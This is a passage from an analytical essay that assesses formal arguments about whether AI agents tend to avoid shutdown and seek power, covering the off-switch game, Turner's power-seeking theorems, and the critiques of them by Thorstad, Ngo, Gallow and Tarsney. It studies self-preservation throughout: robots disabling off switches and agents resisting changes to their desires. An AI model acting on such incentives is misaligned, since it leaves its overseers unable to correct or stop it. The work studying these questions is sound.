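In the toy problem, the human who might press the switch does so at random, so the robot learns nothing from the press. Russell's remedy, which he and his co-authors work out in "The Off-Switch Game", is to make the press informative. The robot's goal is now whatever is good for the human, and it is unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that fetching the coffee is worth 1 to her and a 5 per cent chance that it is worth −1, perhaps because of a medical condition the robot doesn't know about. She knows which is true and will switch the robot off only if the coffee would harm her. Disabling the switch and fetching the coffee is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.95, because in the bad case she stops the robot and the result is 0 instead of −1. The chance of being switched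 off is still 5 per cent and disabling the switch carries no penalty, but the robot now does better to leave it alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general for a human who always chooses correctly. The robot never loses by letting her decide, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. They note that this is exactly analogous to the theorem that free information never hurts, because her decision tells the robot whether the action is worth taking. Two near-truisms therefore support opposite choices. The robot has a reason to disable its off switch because it can't fetch coffee when it is off, and a reason to keep the switch because free information never hurts. Which reason is stronger depends on whether the robot wants coffee or wants what the human wants. A robot that wants what the human wants would still have reason to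 protect itself from accidents such as lightning strikes.

The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If she wrongly presses the switch, or wrongly fails to press it, a fraction $e$ of the time, leaving the switch alone is worth $0.95 - e$, so the robot does better to disable it once $e$ exceeds 5 per cent. Sometimes we would want the robot to prevent a human from switching it off. The paper's example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off in which a robot too certain of what people want has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off, while one too uncertain defers so much that it is of little use.

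### Whether anyone builds such a robot

Russell held that his argument covers any system that works by optimising a fixed, known objective, and that nearly all AI systems in 2019 were of this kind. LeCun's best reply was that they did not work this way. He wrote that engineers train a system in advance to do well by some objective, and that the system then carries out its task "with no regards to the objective". For example, a robot might learn to fetch coffee over thousands of practice runs in which nobody touched its switch. It would learn a route to the kitchen but never compare 0.95 with 0.98, because nothing in its training required it to consider the switch. Its designers used an objective to train it, but the robot need not be maximising anything.

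LeCun added in 2019 that nobody yet had a good design for a machine that devises new strategies for achieving its objective in the real world, but this no longer holds. Tarsney describes agents built on language models. The user states an objective in ordinary words, the model draws up a plan, and the system carries out the plan, revising it as results come in. Such a system could treat the off switch as one more obstacle. Whether it would treat its errand as the only thing that matters is a separate question, which researchers have begun to study with shutdown experiments on real models.

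Pinker gives the counterexamples of his iPhone, which does nothing to stop him dropping it in the toilet, and a bee, which dies when it stings to defend its colony. The phone doesn't plan, so the inequality does not apply to it. The bee's behaviour serves the colony, and dying can serve the colony better than surviving. Both are good evidence against the claim that every complex or intelligent system must preserve itself at all costs, but neither conflicts with the claim about an agent that plans for a goal and needs to survive to achieve it.

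Russell did not treat the arithmetic as a forecast. He told Pinker that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and then restrict the technology or find a way to make it safe. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) is much gloomier, and thinks a loss of control is almost inevitable if developers keep building machines to pursue fixed objectives. The two statements are compatible if developers change course in time. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, moderated much of the 2019 thread and thought the disagreement was mainly about whether people can handle objectives that don't match human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but Russell would not. Bengio worried that more powerful systems would make each mistake more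 harmful and leave people less time to correct it.

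## Theorems about what most reward functions favour

We could predict what the coffee robot would do about its switch because we had chosen its goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to reach similar conclusions without choosing one. They take an environment, consider the goals an agent might have in it, and count how many favour staying switched on. If most do, someone who knows nothing about an agent's goal still has some reason to expect it to avoid shutdown. Critics think the weak thesis cannot support this kind of prediction.

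### Goals as rewards on states

Their model is the Markov decision process, which Russell also used for his robot. It has finitely many states, an action can have a random outcome, and the rewards attached to the states (the reward function) represent the agent's goal. A policy assigns an action to every state. The optimal policy collects the most reward, where a reward one step later counts for $\gamma$ times as much, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so an agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is very patient.

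Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or walk through a one-way door into a hall. From the hall it must go to a library, a workshop or a garden, where it stays forever. We draw a reward between 0 and 1 for every state, including being off, independently and at random. If the robot is so patient that only its long-run average reward matters, then only its final state matters. Each of the four possible final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so switching off is best for a quarter of reward functions and going through the door is best for the other three quarters.

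Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward that the best policy collects starting from state $s$ under the reward function $R$. They subtract $R(s)$ because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. A robot that is off gets one random reward forever, so its power is 1/2. A robot in the hall can choose the best of three, which averages 3/4.

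Averaging over goals avoids the problem with the free birthday candles, where power was a different thing for each agent. But the result depends on which goals we average over. If we were certain that the robot wanted only to be off, being off would be the most powerful state in the model. Turner and colleagues point this out. Thorstad (2024) uses it against them in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, arguing that an agent that regards shutdown as best can seek power, in their sense, by shutting itself down. Because of this dependence on the choice of goals, Turner and colleagues needed a result that does not rely on one view of what agents are likely to want.

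### What "most" means

Suppose we assign four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, to the robot's four end states. There are 24 ways to do this. In six of them, being off gets the 10, and in the other eighteen the robot does better by going through the door. The split is the same for any four different numbers.

"Most" in the theorems refers to this kind of count. One action beats another for most reward functions if, whatever list of rewards we start with, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. The same count applies to beliefs about goals. If a person is certain that the robot wants only to be off, rearranging that belief gives three others, in which the robot wants only the library, only the workshop or only the garden, and all three favour the door.

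So "most" refers to a count of rearrangements, not a probability, unless we think every rearrangement is equally likely, as it is when we draw the rewards independently from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people might be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others. They also write that the count leaves out the information that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

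### The two theorems

One of their two main results is about keeping options open. An agent at a fork can go left or right, and each side has a set of patterns of states it could then follow. If swapping the names of states in pairs can turn every pattern on the left into a pattern on the right, the right side contains a copy of the left. Turner and colleagues prove that, in that case, going right is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions, and leads to at least as much power, however patient the agent is. Their example has two rooms with two spots each. In the right-hand room the agent can stay at either spot. In the left-hand room it can stay at only one, and can visit the other only by going back and forth.

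The proof pairs each reward function that favours going left with one that favours going right, by swapping the rewards of each state on the left and its counterpart on the right. No two reward functions are paired with the same one, so at least as many favour going right as going left. The argument assumes that the agent has no other route to either side and that the right side contains an exact copy of the left, which Turner and colleagues describe as hard to satisfy.

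The other result needs less symmetry but applies only to an agent that cares about its long-run average reward. Such an agent tends to end up in larger sets of end states, so for any single end state, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. The off state is an end state because an agent can't leave it, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player who steps into the nearest ghost gets the "game over" screen immediately, while a player who turns the other way can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most ways of rewarding outcomes therefore favour dodging the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

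Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that if one direction offers 500 times as many options as the other, it is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. If an agent could reach 999 end states besides being switched off, switching off would be best for only one reward function in a thousand.

Shutdown fares badly because the model treats it as a single state from which the robot can reach no others. The results don't single it out as bad. The garden is also best for only a quarter of the robot's goals, and a robot that tends not to stay off also tends not to stand forever in the middle of any given room, though it can pass through and leave.

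The result also depends a good deal on how patient the robot is. With uniform random rewards, the chance that the robot should switch itself off is $\tfrac12-\tfrac{\gamma}{4}$. A robot that looks only one step ahead ($\gamma = 0$) compares being off with being in the hall, and each is better half the time. The chance falls to 27.5 per cent at $\gamma = 0.9$ and approaches 25 per cent as the robot becomes perfectly patient.

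The claim that optimal agents tend to seek power is not a tautology, even with power defined as Turner and colleagues define it, because they give a counterexample. One path leads to a place from which the agent can reach three end states, so its power there is 3/4. The other leads to a place from which it can reach only two of those three, so its power there is 2/3. The path to more power is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a longer route to the two end states that both paths lead to. Like the coffee robot's inequality, the claim is a mathematical result, but real agents and environments may not fit its assumptions, which include a finite world that the agent sees in full, goals that attach rewards to states, and perfect optimisation.

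Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power. They only conjecture that patient agents will gather resources at the expense of others, and they do not yet understand when seeking power in their sense would take power away from anyone else. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) went further, predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70 per cent. Thorstad objects that none of this establishes the strong thesis, since an agent might keep its options open without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. Gallow argues that an agent might even lose options by disempowering people, because it would then have fewer agents to interact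 with.

### Counting sheep

Thorstad's Dreamland problem challenges the counting itself. It replaces the single off state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions.

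In the doorway example, suppose Dreamland has 97 states and takes the place of the off state. With independent rewards, there is a 97 per cent chance that the best place to end up is in Dreamland. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If they accept the conclusion, the danger has an easy remedy, because we could teach machines about Dreamland and most of them would go there. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much the same and value them alike, they give up counting states and can no longer infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

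I think the defender should take the second option. If the robot gives every sheep-counting state the same reward, Dreamland is in effect one state, and the chance that it is best drops from 97 per cent to 25 per cent. We should count only the differences that are likely to matter to an agent's goals. People build machines to change the outside world, for example by delivering coffee or writing software, and for goals like these Dreamland is as useless as being off. This rescues the conclusion about shutdown, but it relies on a premise about the goals people give machines, which the theorem does not supply. Thorstad is right that the counting can't replace that premise.

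In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the result depends on what one counts. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player begins on a platform with five possible moves, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down at once. If we attach rewards to the first move, four out of five goals favour a move that leads to death. If we attach rewards to what the player can bring about later, most goals favour climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli regard agents that we can redirect only between moves as less worrying and less useful than agents that we can redirect between outcomes. This is a sensible reason to count outcomes, though it depends on what we want machines for.

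### Values the agent could have had

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose the doorway robot values being off at 10, the library at 6, the workshop at 3 and the garden at 1. It will switch itself off, even though it would have gone through the door under 18 of the 24 rearrangements of those numbers.

The count would matter if the robot could easily have had the other values. If slightly different training would have given it any of the 24 arrangements, we should expect most robots trained in roughly that way to avoid shutdown. Thorstad doubts that values work like this. He would help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and would not rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping those two numbers gives a person who enjoys robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. He could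 also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500). Adding these options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime but hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

The best reply is that the theorems describe the starting point before we know anything about training, and so show how far training must shift the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training process is 27 times as likely to produce a robot that most prefers being off as one that most prefers any particular other place. With three other places, 27 robots in 30, or 90 per cent, will accept shutdown. With 999 other places, only 27 in 1,026 will, or fewer than 3 per cent. To get back to 90 per cent, the designers would need a process that favours shutdown by a factor of almost 9,000. Turner and colleagues make a similar point when they say that even designers who try to choose well may struggle to find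 rewards that don't encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

This calculation assumes that each additional place gives training another separate chance to go wrong. Thorstad's example of the old lady gives a reason to doubt this, since whatever stops him from robbing her also stops him from murdering her. If a machine learns to reject whole classes of outcomes together, a larger class isn't harder to reject. But if it learns a crude stand-in for what its designers want, many outcomes that nobody intended may satisfy the stand-in. The disagreement is about how training goes wrong, and neither the theorems nor Thorstad's example can settle that.

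### Agents that do not maximise

The original theorems cover only optimal agents, a serious limitation because no real machine of any complexity is optimal. Turner and Tadepalli show that optimality is not needed, and their account instead relies on the agent being retargetable. Roughly, this means that whenever some setting of the agent makes it choose from the smaller of two sets of outcomes, we can rearrange that setting so that it chooses from the larger set. For a maximiser, the setting is its list of rewards.

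In their simplified Pac-Man, the player can run into the ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The table shows how many of these assignments make each kind of agent more likely to end up with a fruit than with the ghost.

| How the agent chooses | Fruit more likely | Ghost more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
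| Takes the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Usually takes the best, with occasional errors | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Picks at random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |

They prove that the tendency also holds in general for several of these agents, and for one that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of its options. Researchers have proposed that last kind as a safer alternative to maximisers.

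This makes the result much more robust, since an agent doesn't have to be perfect, or even try very hard, to show the tendency. But the agent that picks at random has no goal, so survival can't be a means to one. It survives two times in three because two of the three outcomes require it to be alive. The agent that takes the worst outcome also survives more often than not, for the same reason. The result is therefore about how many outcomes require survival, whereas instrumental convergence was supposed to be the claim that survival helps agents get what they want.

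The agent that always takes the ghost is the exception, because no change to its rewards makes it do anything else. Turner and Tadepalli give the real example of a well-known learning algorithm from 2015 that never gets out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward will make it prefer the other rooms. A better explorer might know how to get both a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. If the key is worth more to it than the sword, it may stay in the first room. If the two rewards are swapped, it leaves. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, because part of what makes a method useful is that we can point it at many different tasks.

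If that conjecture is right, then as training methods improve, a larger share of the goals we might train into machines should lead them to avoid shutdown. However, a system can be retargetable in some respects but not others. If a machine would take on any task but always let people switch it off, changing its task would never make it resist shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't apply to decisions that are not retargetable, and they also set aside machines that share human interests. We would have to test a given machine to find out whether its response to shutdown depends on its task.

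### Optimal policies and real machines

Richard Ngo had challenged Turner on realism in an online exchange about the earlier theorems, arguing that studying optimal policies was misguided. He said that the optimal arrangement of neurons for a human's reproductive success would probably have us born knowing vast amounts, but we can't learn from this how people behave. He also thought we don't need to know the optimal policy to understand a real system. He knew almost nothing about the best way to play the strategy game StarCraft, but could still say with confidence that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, was not going to take over the world.

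Turner compared the theorems to physicists' models of spherical cows, which are unrealistic but give a starting point to which one can add the details that matter. Ngo answered that some simple models mislead. In his version, the cow could be made spherical only by giving it infinite weight, so a model that seemed to predict it would roll downhill really predicted that it would swallow the hill.

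"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" contains an example that supports Ngo. At a fork, one side leads to two end states that are easy to find. The other side leads to three, but two of those can each be reached only by taking one particular action out of an astronomically large number. By the formal definition the second side gives more power, since an optimal agent would know which actions to take. But the first side gives more power to an agent that has to learn by trial and error, because such an agent will almost certainly never find the two hidden states. Turner and colleagues therefore sketch another measure, based on the best policy that the agent knows about.

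Turner's best reply was that we can sometimes predict what a capable agent won't do without knowing what it will do. He could not guess how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he was confident that Kasparov would not let him force checkmate in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that most goals go better when a machine stays on, a machine at least as clever as they are can see it too. This is a good answer to the complaint that real agents are not optimal, but it does not answer Ngo's other complaint, which resembles LeCun's point that a trained system need not pursue its training objective. Perhaps neural networks tend to learn rules for how to behave instead of plans for achieving outcomes. If so, training on nearly any reward could produce a system that does well and never develops convergent goals.

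Turner later conceded that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and wrote that ignoring him had been a serious error that made the work much less useful. He still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems about agents that plan using internally represented goals. The mathematics still holds, but its relevance to a given system depends on whether that system plans this way.

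### Plans and the agents that choose them

If so much depends on how agents make decisions, it is odd to call instrumental convergence a fact about the world outside them. Yet some people who worry about AI do, saying that certain strategies are good for most purposes and that any sufficiently capable agent will find them, whatever kind of agent it is.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia entry by the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example. You land on a distant planet and find enormous metal pipes and superconducting cables. You don't know what the structure is for, but you infer that something intelligent built it, because moving matter and energy efficiently helps with so many projects. Yudkowsky calls a kind of strategy convergent if the best strategy for most goals is of that kind. To make "most" more precise, he takes every goal that can be written as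 a computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long, discards those that are impractical to compute, and arbitrarily sets the threshold at 90 per cent of the rest.

This version claims more than that a strategy would help, so it can be refuted in a given case by presenting a better strategy of a different kind. Paying Yudkowsky $20,000 for a plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but someone else sells one for $400. Yudkowsky uses this test to reject the idea that respecting property rights is convergent, because he thinks a machine that wanted only paperclips could make more of them by ignoring everyone's rights. He also insists that convergence describes the space of possible agents and is not a forecast of what any research lab will build. His example, which Thorstad could also have used, is that if you love a particular oak tree, you won't cut it down for timber, even if most of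 the other goals you might have had would favour doing so.

Zack M. Davis and Rob Bensinger, who both write about AI risk, make a bolder claim. Davis described instrumental convergence as a fact about reality, or the space of possible plans, rather than about "AI psychology". Bensinger asks us to imagine picking a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with the odds depending on length. We know only that the plan would achieve something extraordinarily ambitious, such as a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. He thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. On this view the danger comes from the task, whatever kind of mind came up with the plan.

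In January 2026 Turner replied that this conflates two claims. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals favour similar actions, whereas Bensinger claims that most plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Turner argues that both depend on psychology, by which he means anything that affects an AI's choices. The first needs an assumption about how an agent gets from its goals to its actions, as his work with Tadepalli showed. The second needs an assumption about which successful plans an agent is likely to pick, such as that it picks at random according to length. An AI that hates lying and one that hates people would choose differently from the same set of plans.

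Turner accepts that the world determines how much choosing a safe plan lowers the chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best plan for a task has a 90 per cent chance of success but would harm people, and that the best harmless plan has an 80 per cent chance. That ten-point gap doesn't depend on the AI, but an AI that cares only about success will choose the first plan, and one that refuses to harm people will choose the second. If no harmless plan could work, the danger would be in the task, but Turner doesn't think Bensinger or Davis believes this about the tasks they have in mind.

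I think Turner is right about the logic, but one of his readers pointed out that this doesn't show that counting plans is uninformative. Suppose an open sliding door connects two containers of gas, and you want to close it with more than 55 per cent of the particles on one side. You will fail, and the natural explanation is that hardly any arrangements of the particles are that lopsided. In principle, a device could track the particles and open and shut the door at the right moments. But people don't ordinarily close doors that way, so the count predicts the outcome very well. The question is whether training an AI is more like closing a door in the ordinary way or like using the device.

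Designers select among plans by rewarding some, penalising others and trying to give their systems scruples, so the analogy with the ordinary door is far from exact. But their selection may be too weak if dangerous plans are numerous and score well on whatever measure the training uses. Turner accepts that someone might reasonably conjecture that optimising hard for success will by default produce systems that choose dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. This conjecture is about what training does, unlike the claim that most successful plans are dangerous, and one could test it by giving trained systems tasks in which the safer plan is less likely to work.

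## Agents whose goals are drawn at random

Turner's theorems concern an agent that moves forever between the states of a model, where each state has a reward. Gallow and Tarsney ask a similar question with the more general tools of decision theory. They ask what an agent would probably choose if it could want anything and nobody knew what it wanted. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, and Tarsney concludes that it contains a truth of limited use. They differ partly because they disagree about what it means to know nothing about an agent's goals.

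### Sia

Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent machine whose desires nobody carefully designed. She might want to calculate as many digits of π as possible, to put the Nike logo on the face of the moon, or to do something that can't be described in English. She maximises expected utility, and Gallow represents her desires by assigning a number to each possible history of the world. He grants, for the sake of argument, that Sia would have desires, and that training her for a task would not make her especially likely to want to do it.

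He describes the histories finely enough to include which act Sia performed, because she might care about more than how things turn out. A Sia who loves calculating π might prefer not to take a break from it to turn humanity's atoms into something else, and a model in which she cares only about the end result would rule that preference out. Or suppose that for each possible future Sia has an act that is sure to bring it about, and that she also has an act that might bring about any of them. If she cares only about the future, the uncertain act can never be better than all the others, since one of them is sure to bring about her favourite. If she can also care about how she gets there, she might like surprises and choose the uncertain act.

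It is easy to find desires that don't favour the usual convergent means. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, then hoarding resources or improving her mind would keep you waiting. Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each. But the thesis is about what agents are likely to do, so examples like this can't refute it. He therefore puts probabilities on Sia's possible desires, subject to three conditions:

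- Every history has the same average value, so we don't expect her to like any one of them more than another.
- She is as likely to value a history by some amount above the average as by the same amount below it.
- Learning how much she values some histories tells us nothing about how much she values the rest.

An act is convergent, in Gallow's sense, if Sia is more likely to choose it than if she picked at random from her options. With ten options, a 12 per cent chance would be enough, so an act can be convergent even if Sia probably won't choose it.

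### Even odds and a floor

When Sia has a single decision to make between two acts, she is exactly as likely to prefer either, however complicated the acts and their consequences. We can take any desires she might have and flip each value to the other side of the average, so that a history she valued at 3 above the average is now 3 below it. Gallow's conditions make the flipped desires exactly as likely as the original ones, and flipping reverses her preference between the two acts. Desires that favour one act are therefore exactly as likely as desires that favour the other. If her single decision were whether to let people switch her off or stop them, we should give even odds to each.

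With three or more acts, the acts need not be equally likely to be best, but each of $n$ acts has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. The chance is lowest for an act that could lead to an enormous number of different histories. Its expected value averages over so many unrelated numbers that it almost certainly lies close to the overall average. With three acts, such an act is best only if both of the others fall below the average. Each has a 50 per cent chance of doing so, which gives 25 per cent.

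The same reasoning explains the first of the three biases that Gallow finds, a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Here he adds the assumption that the value of every history comes from the same bell curve. He measures how little an act $A$ leaves to chance by

$$\|P_A\|=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that $A$ leads to history $W$. The measure is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for an act that amounts to a coin toss between two histories. If Sia can choose between two certain acts and one coin toss, each certain act has about a 35 per cent chance of being best and the coin toss has about 30 per cent. A certain act is also more likely to be the worst, because its value isn't averaged with anything.

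Gallow doubts that this bias has much to do with the means on Bostrom's list. If anything, Sia leaves more to chance by improving her own mind, because she can't foresee what she will choose once she is cleverer. A plan to remove humans in order to make the world more predictable might itself be very unpredictable, because it would depend on how they responded. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

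### Keeping her desires

Gallow agrees with Bostrom that Sia is likely to resist changes to what she wants, at least in simple cases. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, $a$ and $b$, and can first change her desires in a way that guarantees she will choose $a$. If she cares only about which prize she gets, the change can't help her. Half the time she already prefers $a$ and would choose it anyway, and half the time she prefers $b$ and would end up with $a$ instead.

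The bias remains if she also cares whether her desires change. She then chooses among three histories, one in which she changes her desires and gets $a$, and two in which she keeps them, one for each prize. If all three values are drawn from the same bell curve, each history is equally likely to be the best, so she keeps her desires two times in three.

Gallow gives a counterexample to the claim that preserving your desires always helps you satisfy them. Sia wants only to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing it makes her want only to press the right-hand one, and pressing that makes her want only to press the left-hand one again. She can't press the left-hand button at all without letting her desires change. Gallow still considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

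*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. This is a fair challenge to the idea that changing one's mind is irrational. It has less force against Sia, because in Gallow's model she decides whether to change her desires while she still has them, and judges the results by those desires.

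### Take or wait

The remaining bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. In Gallow's game Take or Wait, Sia sees one prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes and she has to take the last one if she reaches it, the probability that she takes the first is only one in five.

A resolute chooser settles on a plan at the start and sticks to it. She has five plans, one for each prize, and none leaves anything to chance. If the prizes' values come from the same bell curve, each plan is equally likely to be best, and only one of them starts with taking the first prize. A sophisticated chooser, who predicts her own later choices and takes them as given, gets the same result by comparing the first prize with whichever of the other four she likes most. She has an even chance of preferring the first prize to any given one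 of the others, but a much smaller chance of preferring it to all four.

Gallow's Russian roulette case shows that this can differ from a bias towards survival, even though a dead agent makes no choices. At each stage Sia can take a safe option, which certainly keeps her alive but ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again.

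Suppose the game lasts at most four rounds, so that Sia can plan to play zero, one, two, three or four. Gallow imagines a resolute Sia who is equally likely to choose any of these five plans. In four cases out of five she starts by playing, so her preference for more choices leads her to risk her life. Her chance of dying is 52 per cent if she plans to play all four rounds, and about 28 per cent on average over the five plans.

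The case is a good reason not to equate having more choices with survival, but it is unusual because the safe option ends the game. Usually, an agent that plays safe has more decisions ahead of it than one that risks death. The robot in the doorway is a more ordinary case, because it loses all its later choices if it is switched off and none if it stays on. Gallow replies to this sort of point that everything depends on which decisions Sia will face. He knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to those, though he thinks there is one for her desires.

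### The missing tool

A reader commenting on Gallow's online draft, *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), objected that none of his decisions included an act that resembled gaining resources or improving technology. Gallow had shown that any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred, but the thesis is about first steps. Even so, most of the best plans might begin with building better tools. In Take or Wait, for example, every pair of prizes has even odds, yet Sia waits four times in five.

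The reader described a world with a million time steps, in which an agent can either make small changes directly or first develop the means to make larger ones. Gallow answered that he had wanted to prove things about every decision, not a particular one. He said two biases would work against each other in this world. More plans might begin with developing the means, but those plans might also be less predictable, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger. The reader replied that even if one removed both biases, by making everything certain and keeping the number of acts the same, developing the means would still be valuable.

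Suppose Sia has two days and a dial that starts at 0. Each day she can turn it one notch up or down. On the first day she can instead build a tool that lets her turn the dial five notches up or down on the second day, rather than one. Each of her three first moves leads to two possible histories, and she faces no uncertainty about outcomes. If the values she assigns to the six histories are drawn independently from the same bell curve, she builds the tool one time in three, the same rate as if she picked her first move at random. So in this case the tool isn't convergent even by Gallow's generous standard.

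But suppose that Sia cares only about where the dial ends up. If she wants it as high or as low as possible, she always builds the tool, because 5 is more than 2. If she wants it close to a favourite position, she builds the tool whenever that position is more than 3.5 notches from 0. How likely that is depends on how far away her favourite might be.

| What Sia wants | How often she builds the tool |
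|---|---|
| Values each of the six histories independently | 33% |
| The dial as high as possible, or as low as possible | 100% |
| The dial close to a favourite position, equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10 | 65% |
| The dial close to a favourite position, equally likely to be anywhere from −4 to 4 | 12.5% |

Gallow's mathematics is therefore correct, but his third condition removes most of what makes resources useful. Resources help an agent get more of something or get closer to something, and this matters only if the agent values similar outcomes similarly. Under his condition, knowing that Sia loves a world with a million paperclips gives us no reason to think she would like a world with a million and one. Other readers of the draft made this complaint, and Gallow asked which distribution they would use instead. His question is reasonable, since any alternative requires a judgement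 about which outcomes an agent would find similar, and the table shows how much the result depends on the distribution chosen. Still, if Gallow's condition poorly describes any agent that people would build or meet, his failure to find a bias towards resources is weak evidence that there is none.

### What Tarsney assumes

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions. His agent also maximises expected utility, but it cares only about final outcomes, of which there are at least three. He represents ignorance of its goals by placing three conditions on how likely it is to have any given set of values. Any assignment of values to outcomes must be as likely as the same values assigned in any other order. No range of possible goals can have zero probability. Finally, the agent must not value every outcome equally, because then it would have nothing to pursue. He calls an agent that meets these conditions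 a random agent, and assumes that it tosses a coin when its options are equally good.

Tarsney allows populations that Gallow's conditions exclude, because he doesn't require the values to be independent of each other or good and bad surprises to be symmetrical. Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent must choose between getting the first for certain and an even chance of the second or the third. Under Gallow's conditions, the agent is equally likely to choose either option. But suppose almost every agent in the population cares about only one outcome, which is equally likely to be any of the four. Then about half of them want the second or third outcome and choose the gamble, while a quarter want the first and choose certainty. The last quarter want the fourth outcome and toss a coin. This population satisfies Tarsney's conditions, so he can't conclude that the two choices are equally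 likely.

He treats each position an agent could be in as the set of all the lotteries the agent could bring about from there, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A position is worth as much to the agent as the best lottery in it. Unlike Turner and colleagues, he does not assume that an agent collects rewards from states along the way.

A ranking of positions can then be convergent to three degrees. It is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two positions is at least as likely to pick the higher-ranked one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to pick it, and absolutely convergent if the agent picks it with probability 1. Each of these must hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions. The question is whether any ranking of positions by power meets these definitions.

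### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney offers four definitions of power. All of them compare what an agent could bring about from two positions, without mentioning what it wants.

| Definition | Position B gives more power than position A if | What Tarsney proves |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | B contains every lottery in A, and others too | Strictly but not absolutely convergent |
| Interiority | B contains every lottery in A, with room to shift the odds a little in any direction | Absolutely convergent |
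| Permuted inclusion | B would pass the inclusion test if we swapped the names of some outcomes in A | Weakly convergent only |
| Permuted interiority | B would pass the interiority test if we swapped the names of some outcomes in A | Strictly but not absolutely convergent |

Suppose a machine controls whether a factory makes bolts, nails or screws. In position A it can choose bolts or nails, and in position B it can choose any of the three, so B has more power by inclusion. If the machine values all three differently and each is equally likely to be its favorite, there is a one-in-three chance that it likes screws best and strictly prefers B. Otherwise the positions are equally good and it tosses a coin. It therefore chooses B two times in three.

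To illustrate interiority, suppose that in A the machine can give any one product a 60 per cent chance and each of the others 20 per cent, while in B it can give any one product 80 per cent and each of the others 10 per cent. Whichever product a machine likes best, it prefers B, unless it is indifferent between all of them. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power often work like this, because they raise an agent's chance of success at whatever it tries to do.

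The permuted versions let us compare positions that lead to different outcomes. If we don't know what an agent wants, a position that offers bolts or nails should count as equal in power to one that offers nails or screws. But under permuted inclusion, a randomly drawn agent need not be more likely to choose the position with more power. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for the first, second and third outcomes. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the names of the first two outcomes, the lottery from going up matches the first of those from going down, so going down gives more power. Yet an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one that prefers the second goes down, so a randomly drawn agent is equally likely to do either. The second lottery from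 going down helps only agents that would have gone down without it.

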